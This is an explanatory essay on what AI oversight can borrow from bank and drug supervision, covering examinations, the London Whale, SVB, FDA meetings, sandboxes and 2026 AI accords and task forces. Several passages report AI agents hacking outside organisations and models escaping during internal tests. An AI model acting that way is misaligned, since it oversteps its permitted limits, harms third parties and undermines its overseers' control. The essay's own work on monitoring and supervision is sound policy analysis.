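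Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash at short notice) and sensitivity to market movements. A bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance and needs approval to change its directors or senior managers, according to Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026). The rating is confidential, so investors and customers don't see it.

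When examiners find a fault, the agency can respond in stages:

1. It sends the bank a private notice, called a "matter requiring attention", that describes the problem and asks the bank to correct it.
2. It lowers the bank's rating, or has the directors sign a private agreement to make changes.
3. It issues a formal order, which it normally has to publish.
4. It fines the bank, removes its managers or closes it.

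For about a century after Congress created the OCC in 1863, the agency had few legal options between criticising a bank in private and shutting it down, so it often tolerated violations. In 1966 Congress gave it the power to order banks to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 the power to impose fines. The FDA had a similar problem with Vioxx, because it could only negotiate over the label or try to withdraw the drug.

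### What a report would leave out

Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, gives an example of why regulators want people inside a bank. Early international rules required banks to hold capital against a promise to lend that lasted more than a year, but not against a shorter one. Many banks therefore began offering credit lines that lasted just under a year. They could have reported all of these accurately and still taken more risk than regulators had intended.

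Regulators closed that gap after 2008. Tarullo has since heard that some banks offer credit lines that are officially "uncommitted" while informally assuring customers that the money will be available. Banks don't have to report uncommitted lines, so a regulator would probably learn about the assurances only by talking to staff or reading their correspondence.

Nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure, so regulators set limits on things they can measure, such as the ratio of capital to loans. Examiners have to judge whether a bank that meets those limits is as safe as the limits were meant to make it, and they can't write all their questions in advance.

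### Checking a bank's mathematics

Large banks use mathematical models to approve loans, price investments and estimate how much they could lose. One common estimate is value at risk. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $100 million at 95% confidence, it expects to lose more than $100 million on one trading day in 20. Regulators let some large banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they need. A bank can hold less capital if its model underestimates its losses, so it has an incentive to be optimistic, as an AI developer does when it tests its own product.

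In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on this problem. They asked banks to keep a list of their models and to have each one challenged by competent people who had not built it and had no stake in its success. These reviewers should:

- examine the theory, data and assumptions behind the model;
- monitor whether it still works as conditions change, and compare it with alternatives;
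- compare its predictions with what actually happened.

The last check is easy for value at risk. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed a 95% estimate on about 12 or 13 days. If they exceed it on 40, the model almost certainly understates the risk. Examiners mostly judge whether the bank has done this work properly, and look at the model itself when they have doubts.

The 2011 guidance was not legally binding, but examiners could criticise a bank for ignoring it. The three agencies loosened the guidance on 17 April 2026. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the updated version asks banks to match their checks to their size and use of models, and that examiners will not criticise banks that depart from it. The update excludes generative AI and AI agents, but the agencies plan to ask banks for information about both.

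The exclusion is understandable. A bank can check a value-at-risk estimate against the market within a day, but a language model that summarises a loan application produces no number to compare with the outcome. Nobody can fully explain why the language model works, which makes the first check difficult. Still, the banks' newest models now have the least specific guidance. Tolomia reports that JPMorgan Chase plans to use agents that can work for hours without human intervention.

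Reuters reported that AI now comes up in every routine examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve. According to Tolomia's summary of that report, examiners ask what limits a bank has put on a model's behaviour, how people review its work, whether the bank can shut it down in an emergency and who may do so. Examiners also ask whether the bank could drop a supplier whose system had been compromised. No American official has a standing right to ask the supplier the same questions.

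Bank regulators may be able to examine AI developers indirectly, under a 1962 law that lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had used the law to visit an Amazon cloud-computing site, where they could read documents on Amazon's laptops but not take copies away. It is unclear whether the law covers supplying a general-purpose AI model.

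### The London Whale: 65 examiners and a missing portfolio

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are essentially bets on whether companies will repay their debts. Other traders called the man placing the bets the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. He worked for JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The portfolio's face value roughly tripled in the first three months of the year, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

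The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan. In March 2013 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on how they had missed the problem. It found that the bank had:

- not told the OCC how large, complex and risky the portfolio had become;
- left the portfolio's results out of routine reports;
- answered the OCC's questions with general assurances and combined figures that were little help;
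- initially denied that it had problems valuing the trades.

The subcommittee also blamed the OCC. Some of the office's monthly reports stopped arriving, and the examiners didn't notice. The office exceeded its internal risk limits more than 330 times between January and April, but the OCC did not investigate. The OCC also failed to question a new model that halved the office's value at risk in late January, from $132 million to $66 million.

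JPMorgan's own investigation later found that employees had been running the new model through spreadsheets and copying in data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, so the result was half what it should have been. The guidance on checking models was nine months old at the time.

The OCC's examiners could see that the office's reported risk had halved while it kept breaking its limits, and they had the legal power to demand an explanation. JPMorgan's concealment made their job much harder, but they had enough information to become suspicious without finding the faulty formula.

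In September 2013, JPMorgan paid about $920 million in penalties to four American and British regulators. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority imposed part of this because the bank had not been open with the regulator, a rare example of a large penalty for lack of candour.

### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 findings and no order

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and grew very quickly. The FDIC's insurance limit left 94% of its deposits uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. SVB had invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. It reported $15 billion of equity at the end of that year, but the figure would have been about minus $3 billion if it had valued its bonds at market prices, according to a calculation that Tarullo cites. The rules did not require SVB to count most of these losses unless it sold the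 bonds, so its official capital looked healthy.

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold some of its bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning.

The Federal Reserve published a critical review of its own work in April 2023. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In November 2021, examiners issued six findings about how the bank managed liquidity. In May 2022, they added three about its board, risk management and internal audit, and that summer they lowered its management rating. They then started drafting a private agreement to make the bank improve, but had not finished it when the bank collapsed about seven months later.

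The examiners recorded many of SVB's weaknesses but never forced it to fix them. Tarullo finds that they also concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to its shortage of liquidity. When SVB's models of liquidity and interest-rate risk gave worrying results, the bank changed the models' assumptions, and Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning sign for supervisors.

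The Federal Reserve's review also found that its supervisory workforce shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. The 31 findings suggest that the existing examiners mainly needed to act faster, or needed their superiors to let them do so, though more examiners might also have helped.

### Whether supervision makes banks safer

Failures like these give a biased picture because the public rarely hears about a bank that examiners saved. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked for better evidence in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (*Journal of Finance*, 2020).

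Examiners spend more time on banks that worry them, so the economists could not just compare closely supervised banks with others. They used the Federal Reserve's division of the country into 12 districts. Records of examiners' hours showed that the largest few banks in each district received extra attention, even after allowing for their size and risk. A bank might be among the five largest in one district, while a bank of the same size in a district with more big banks was not. The economists matched such pairs and compared the banks' performance.

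The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or make less profit, which suggests that supervision reduced risk without much cost to the banks. The matching can't rule out every other difference between the top banks in a district and their counterparts elsewhere, but the design is much stronger than a collection of case studies.

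In 1983 a federal regulator moved the office that supervised savings and loan associations in five southern states from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the office's supervisory staff chose not to move, and examinations became less frequent. Kandrac and Schlusche found in 2021 that the associations in those states then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere and were more likely to fail.

Tarullo accepts that supervision has made banks safer overall but doubts that it can reliably catch serious dangers at banks that comply with the rules. He blames incentives more than laziness or corruption. Agency leaders can't watch everything their examiners do, so they set priorities, which turn into checklists. An examiner who works through the checklist is safe from criticism, but one who neglects it to pursue an unusual worry may annoy superiors right away to prevent a failure that will probably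 never happen. Tarullo has raised this with many supervisors over the years, and says most gave some version of the same answer.

Even leaders who want tough supervision can therefore end up with examiners who miss new kinds of danger. The checklist can also lead examiners to pester banks about trivial faults, so banks may be right to complain that supervision is intrusive even when it is failing to make them safer.

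Politics makes the problem worse, because in good times almost everyone wants banks to lend more. Tarullo recalls that in 2006, members of Congress from both parties attacked regulators for proposing guidance on commercial property loans. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans. AI regulators may face similar pressure while the industry is growing and no disaster has happened.

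### Proposals to examine AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills makes the best-developed argument for extending this kind of oversight to AI. Under his scheme, the law would forbid companies to train models above a compute threshold unless they agreed to supervision. Developers would submit regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then ask for more documents, interview staff and sit in on internal meetings.

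At first, supervisors would mostly learn, and spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. Wills argues that this suits a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules and whose worst dangers are still speculative. A government could build expertise now without imposing strict limits, and tighten its control later if necessary.

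Wills acknowledges that supervisors might use their discretion unfairly, slow useful innovation or grow too close to the companies. Their files would also attract hackers. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach would work, where the goal outweighs the dangers of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. The last is the hardest to establish, because SVB's supervisors had most of the powers he recommends and the bank still failed.

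A more intensive version, called dedicated continuous supervision, would give each developer its own permanent team. The team would constantly monitor routine information, such as records from the company's internal monitoring systems, and occasionally investigate something in depth, for instance by repeating a safety test that produced a surprising result. It would not necessarily work in the company's offices. American nuclear inspectors work at the plants, but British bank supervisors usually don't work at the banks, because they can do most of their work remotely.

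Supporters point out that developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model, while some of the worst risks could arise months earlier, when the company is using the model for AI research. A standing examiner would not have to wait for a release. The cost would also be manageable, because perhaps half a dozen American companies at most are working at the frontier.

But a permanent team would still depend heavily on the company to select and summarise information, just as the OCC relied on JPMorgan's routine reports. The team would need to take some of its own samples from the raw logs and notice when a report did not arrive.

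### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission already has some of these powers. Through the AI Office, it can require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance with the AI Act. If that is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, officials can test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. They can request access through the model's ordinary interface or more extensive access, including to its source code.

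Officials can also question the company in what the Act calls a structured dialogue, which can cover its internal testing and safeguards. This is weaker than the OCC's power to question a particular manager under oath. Bank examiners can browse, but a formal request from the Commission has to state its legal basis and purpose and specify the information required. This makes officials less likely to find a problem they didn't already suspect.

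In October 2026, about two months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack. It sent a similar request to Anthropic, which had disclosed that Claude attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission wanted more details about the breaches and asked whether they had affected anyone in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

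On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. This suggests the Commission had not used its power to test a model in either case. The requests came more than two months after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, whereas a permanent team could have started asking questions the same day.

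Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed. The Act excludes research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report suggests one way round this exclusion: treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

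OpenAI's case may be easier for the Commission than Anthropic's. OpenAI would find it harder to invoke the exclusion for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, if it was already selling that model in Europe at the time. If the exclusion protects such tests, the AI Office will have much weaker powers over models still inside the company than over models customers are already using.

### The American route: subpoenas and a lawsuit

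American officials have instead used powers they already had for other purposes. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC had begun the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

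On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded that its executives testify. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has told investors that it expects disproportionate scrutiny from the government. Whether or not that expectation is fair, an agency that chooses its targets one at a time is more open to suspicion of singling out a company than one that examines every company each year.

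The FTC can compel a lot of information, but it has to connect its questions to unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. If a company truthfully told customers very little about a dangerous model that it used only internally, the FTC might struggle to find a violation. Its demands for documents also help the government prepare for possible litigation, so the company's lawyers have good reason to answer narrowly. A bank manager, by contrast, can tell an examiner about a weakness and expect a private request to fix it, at least the first time.

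California has a connection with OpenAI that it lacks with other developers, because OpenAI began as a charity. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could therefore have objected when the company restructured in 2025. That October, his office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that set conditions for not objecting (California Attorney General, 2025). OpenAI agreed, among other things, to keep a safety committee with the power to halt the release of a model. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

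Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, and later subpoenaed OpenAI about the security of its models, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The restructuring agreement gave Bonta an extra reason to ask whether OpenAI was keeping its promises, but state law lets an attorney general issue investigative subpoenas without one.

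Within weeks, by 16 November, California had sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, quotes the accusation that the company built agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. A lawsuit can uncover documents that OpenAI would never have volunteered, and some may become public. But California won't learn what OpenAI's next model can do from a lawsuit about one past incident.

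### Who would do the examining

Even with full legal access, a regulator needs staff who can understand what they find. The available headcounts give a sense of scale, though they are not directly comparable.

| Body | Staff | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| OCC team at JPMorgan, 2012 | About 65 examiners for one bank | None directly |
| Federal Reserve supervisors, 2022 | About 3,700 | None directly |
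| EU AI Office, 2025 | More than 125, including staff who promote AI or fund research | Can demand information and test models |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | More than 100 technical staff | Tests models by agreement, with no power to compel |
| FTC, recent years | Roughly 1,100 to 1,300 for all consumer protection and competition work | Can demand documents and testimony about possible violations |

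To examine six developers with teams as large as those the Federal Reserve once assigned to its largest banks, the AI Office would need 90 to 120 people. That is nearly its entire 2025 workforce, and only one of its units specialises in AI safety. It could probably investigate one or two companies thoroughly, but not examine all six continuously. The British institute has more of the right expertise, but a developer can refuse to cooperate with it. The American state offices that will receive incident reports are still being built up, and none has the legal power to run a bank-style examination.

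Banking also shows how hard it is for supervisors to keep up with a growing industry. The five largest American banking groups had combined assets of about $2.3 trillion in 1999 and $13.2 trillion in 2024. Over the same period, the number of OCC examiners grew by only about 27%, according to Tarullo. He doubts that the average examiner at a large bank has the expertise to find hidden risks in complicated trades. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would cut the supervisory staff at its Washington headquarters by 30%.

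Tarullo thinks AI may be the best hope of making up the shortfall. An agency could have its own model read the banks' reports, market data and confidential files, and flag anything odd for a person to investigate. Supervisors would have to record what they did about each warning, which might also make them rely less on the checklist. A regulator of AI developers could do the same with the developers' logs, but it would probably have to get its best model from one of the companies it was examining.

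## Dialogue with regulators

Dialogue is an exchange between a company and a regulator before or outside a formal decision. For example, before spending tens of millions of dollars on a trial, a drug company can ask the FDA whether it would accept the result. Unlike disclosure, which goes only from the company to the regulator, dialogue includes the regulator's response. It also differs from lobbying, which is an attempt to change the rules, and from negotiation over a penalty, which begins only once the regulator thinks the company has broken a rule.

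In practice, asking a regulator for guidance is hard to separate from trying to influence it. A company that asks how a rule applies to its new product usually hopes for a lenient answer, and may get one by describing the technology in a flattering way. But both sides have good reasons to talk. The regulator hears about new products early and can question the engineers who understand them. The company finds out what evidence it will need while it can still change its plans.

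### How the FDA runs a meeting

The FDA has the most developed system. Every five years it agrees timetables with the industry, which pays fees towards the cost of reviews. Under the current agreement, companies can request six kinds of formal meeting:

| Meeting | Purpose | Held within | Company's briefing package due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Rescuing a stalled programme or dealing with an important safety issue | 30 days of the request | With the request |
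| Type B | Milestones, such as the first human trial or the application for approval | 60 days | 30 days before the meeting |
| Type B (end of phase) | Planning the next trials after phase 1 or phase 2 | 70 days | 50 days before the meeting |
| Type C | Most other questions | 75 days | 47 days before the meeting |
| Type D | One or two narrow questions | 50 days | With the request |
| INTERACT | Very new kinds of product, at an early stage | 75 days | With the request |

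The company has to send specific questions, such as whether the FDA agrees that deaths within one year are a suitable primary endpoint. The briefing package contains the data behind each question. FDA staff send preliminary written answers a few days before the meeting, and companies sometimes cancel the meeting because the answers are clear enough.

The FDA then has 30 days to issue minutes, which list what the two sides agreed on, where they disagreed and what each will do next. The minutes preserve the advice if the official who gave it leaves before the company applies for approval, which may be years later. They also carry some legal weight. If a company runs its phase 3 trials as agreed at an end-of-phase-2 meeting, regulations require the FDA to presume that the trials' design is good enough to support approval, unless a significant scientific development intervenes.

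A company that wants a firmer promise can ask the FDA to assess the full plan of a trial. If they agree in writing on the trial's design, the FDA can abandon the agreement after the trial starts only if the company consents or a senior official finds a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug. In October 2013 the FDA used this exception against Amarin, the maker of a heart drug called Vascepa. Vascepa lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and trials of other drugs had made officials doubt that this would prevent heart attacks. Amarin appealed and lost, but a larger trial in 2018 found that Vascepa did reduce heart attacks and strokes. The agreement still forced officials to give a scientific reason for changing their minds, which Amarin could contest.

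### Testing under supervision: the sandbox

In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new product on a limited number of real customers while the regulator watches. Each company gets a case officer, who agrees with it how long the test will last and how customers will be protected. The FCA can grant a restricted licence, relax some of its own rules or promise not to take enforcement action over the agreed test.

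The FCA received 146 applications in its first two rounds and accepted 50. It reported in 2017 that about 90% of the companies that completed a test in the first round had continued towards a wider launch. That figure shows little on its own, because the FCA had picked companies it thought were ready.

In a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox than similar companies outside it, and were about 50% more likely to raise any. They think this was because investors knew more about these companies and worried less about regulation. Some of the effect could still come from selection, since the FCA may have chosen companies that would have raised more anyway. The study did not measure whether customers were safer. Brown and Piroska warned in 2021 of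 "riskwashing", in which a regulator's involvement makes a risky product look safe.

The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what happens in the test, but it remains liable for any harm. A sandbox could work well for an AI tool that sorts job applications, because the authority can limit how many applicants the tool affects. Sandboxes suit frontier models less well. A limit on customers would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an internal test.

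### Aduhelm: when the regulator helps make the case

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug later sold as Aduhelm, because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. Data that came in later showed that, in one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial, which had the same design, found no benefit.

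Biogen and the FDA spent much of the next year working out how to interpret this. According to the health news site STAT, the contact began in May 2019, when a senior Biogen scientist met off the record at a conference with the official who oversaw the FDA's review of neurology drugs.

Two committees of the House of Representatives published an inquiry into the drug's approval in December 2022. They found that:

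- FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019, and the FDA had not properly recorded all of its contacts;
- the two sides spent months preparing a joint briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers, which did not adequately represent disagreement inside the agency;
- the FDA considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to a faster route after a three-week review.

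The advisers had voted in November 2020 on whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021. It relied on the drug's ability to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, because it considered removing amyloid reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

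In response to the inquiry, the FDA said it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data. It said its job includes frequent contact with companies to make sure it has the information it needs, and that it had already started making some of the changes the committees recommended. An internal FDA review had earlier concluded that the collaboration went beyond the norm in some respects but was appropriate in the circumstances.

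The FDA's argument for frequent contact with Biogen is reasonable, because two identical trials had contradicted each other and patients had few other options. Its officials may also have been broadly right about amyloid, since a similar drug, lecanemab, later slowed patients' decline in a large trial. The missing records are much harder to defend, because the FDA already had a system for keeping them. The agency also let officials who had helped Biogen interpret its results take a leading part in judging those results.

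Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for Aduhelm outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024.

### Regulatory capture and how to limit it

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Regulatory capture can work through money or jobs, but it can also happen without corruption, when officials spend so much time with a company's experts and data that they come to see its problems the way it does. The FAA is exposed to this because it delegates much of its checking to manufacturers' employees. The FDA is also exposed, and companies' fees pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on medicines.

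In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss argue that diagnosing capture requires evidence that the industry pushed for a decision and that the decision harmed the public interest. It is not enough that the industry liked the decision. The FDA's approval of Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, is a borderline case by this standard. Biogen pushed for approval, but so did the Alzheimer's Association, which represents patients and their families.

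Written minutes are the safeguard that takes the least effort, and they let an inspector or a court find out later who suggested what. A regulator can also have one team advise a company and another judge its application. The second team will lack some of what the first team learned, so this separation makes most sense for the largest decisions.

Limits on moving between jobs at regulators and in industry are more contentious. Bien and Prasad reported in the *BMJ* in 2016 that, of 26 cancer and blood-disease reviewers who had left the FDA, 15 went on to work for or advise drug companies. An official who hopes for such a job may go easy on a future employer or be strict to show expertise. deHaan and colleagues found some support for the second possibility in 2015. Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who later joined firms that defend its targets had, on average, won tougher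 outcomes than their colleagues, but this did not hold for those based in Washington.

American law bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most. Strict rules of this kind would make it harder to staff an AI regulator, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer. The US government has already had trouble with one such hire. In the spring of 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became director of the federal centre that tests AI models and was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

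### Testing agreements with government institutes

That centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and has since changed its name. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give its predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Axios reports that the newer agreements cover tests before release, further assessments afterwards and joint research. They are separate from the 30-day early access in the June executive order.

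Britain's AI Security Institute works in much the same way. Several leading developers agreed at a summit in November 2023 that governments should be able to test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the institute that access. Cooperation has since improved, and by the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models.

These arrangements most resemble the technical part of an FDA meeting, because specialists on both sides work on the same problem. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of getting the report. A formal investigation would very likely have taken longer, and OpenAI might have been more reluctant to invite one.

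The agreements produce a much smaller public record than a drug review does. The American and British institutes published joint reports on two models in late 2024. Otherwise, outsiders mostly learn about the tests from developers' system cards, where the company decides how much to include. Neither institute can block a release, and a developer can reject its advice. The government does not promise that a model which passes the tests will be free of later restrictions. An AI developer therefore gets useful technical help but little of the predictability that a drug company gets from its minutes.

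### The April 2026 meeting on Mythos

In early 2026 Anthropic found that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover software flaws on a scale that no existing tool or human team could match. The model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, including one 27 years old. Anthropic privately briefed senior federal officials and consulted CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It then decided not to make the model generally available, and gave selected companies supervised access so they could repair their software.

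On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced this programme, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Bank of America to an unannounced meeting at the Treasury. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive was also invited but could not attend. The most detailed legal analysis is Ovais Rehman Shah's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. Shah reports that the meeting produced no rules, no written record and no public statement. Someone may have taken private notes, but neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve would answer journalists' questions.

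The exchange succeeded in one respect. Anthropic found something dangerous and told the government before telling the public, and the government warned companies that might be attacked. No American law required Anthropic to tell the government.

The five banks, however, left without knowing what the officials expected of them. Shah describes how this could hurt a bank in court if hackers later broke into it. Its shareholders could accuse the directors of ignoring a warning, or the SEC could ask why the bank had not told investors about the risk. The FTC might argue that security that was reasonable in March had become unreasonable after 7 April. Without a record, the bank would struggle to show what the warning was and whether its response made sense.

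Shah proposes that agencies write a confidential summary of any such meeting and send it to everyone who attended. Each company would give the summary to its board's risk committee and document its response. Regulators would also say in advance what kinds of discovery justify a meeting and which institutions must attend. Officials might object that a written summary could come out in a lawsuit or limit what they can do next time. Shah answers that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions, which the officials cannot correct.

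The proposal is modest, and the FDA's experience suggests that regulators can keep minutes of confidential meetings without scaring companies away. But the proposal would mainly help the banks. Anthropic's earlier briefings to officials on what Mythos could do matter more for overseeing AI, and a summary of the bank meeting might reveal little about them. If Anthropic left something out of those briefings, an investigator would need a record of them to prove it.

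The warning did influence policy. Center for American Progress traces the June executive order on early access back to the April announcement about Mythos.

### The White House accord

The next prominent exchange came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in front of cameras. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not sign it. Trump published the text, a single page plus a page of signatures, on social media.

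Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the accord asks of companies:

1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

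Banks have long used a similar structure, but bank examiners can read the auditors' findings. Every report under the accord stays inside the company, and the government gains no right to see it. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The people in the room disagreed about how much it had settled, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Public promises can still have some force, because employees, journalists and customers can compare them with what a company does, and the FTC could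 take action against a company that misrepresents its controls to consumers. The task force's December meeting with the companies, covered in The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), also gave dates to some of the promises.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff and is meant to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). If the task force does consult people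 outside the industry, that would be a sensible precaution against regulatory capture.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It is unclear whether the task force will dissolve then or only has to report by then. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes a group established for 120 days, while AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) describes a deadline for reporting on the technology's risks and opportunities. If the task force dissolves in February, developers will have to start again with different officials, and anything the first group learned but did not record may be lost.

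The task force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). A separate working group oversees the accord. Clayton told CNBC that its purpose included making sure "we're in dialogue with the frontier labs". Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to Bloomberg (cited in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

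The White House issued a summary of that meeting, which is better than the silence after the Treasury meeting, but a press summary includes only what the host wants to publicise. FDA minutes also record disagreements, and the company gets a copy it can challenge.

The task force also combines dialogue with enforcement. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, leads the task force's law enforcement committee, and the FTC sent its long document demands to Anthropic and OpenAI the day before the first meeting. Developers may therefore reasonably send lawyers instead of engineers to discuss worrying test results.

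The companies may end up talking mostly to one another. The accord encourages them to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that Clayton will tacitly let them form a self-regulatory body. Clayton used to chair the SEC, which oversees such a body for stockbrokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In the article, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and judge their own compliance. Nguyen points out that FINRA has thousands of members, and that its board includes public-interest directors who can resist attempts by a few large firms to control it. Nguyen would include hospitals, banks and public interest groups in an AI equivalent, and let them take complaints to a government overseer.

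FINRA also has legal backing that the accord lacks. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine or expel its members. Most American brokers who deal with the public must belong to it by law, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. An AI developer could leave a voluntary body if it disliked a ruling.

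## Why model capabilities are hard to disclose

Developers often don't know what their models can do, which makes a duty to report it hard to meet. Even a candid company may be unable to say whether its newest model would help a beginner make a virus, or how often the model would ignore an instruction. Drug and aircraft makers have some of the same problems, and their regulators have found partial answers, but other problems are specific to AI.

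### What a capability statement has to contain

A regulator would learn very little from a developer's statement that its model "cannot help with biological weapons". To check the statement, or compare it with another company's, the regulator would need to know:

- which version of the model the developer tested;
- which safeguards were on, because a filter that refuses questions about viruses can make a capable model look harmless, and someone who stole the model would get it without the filter;
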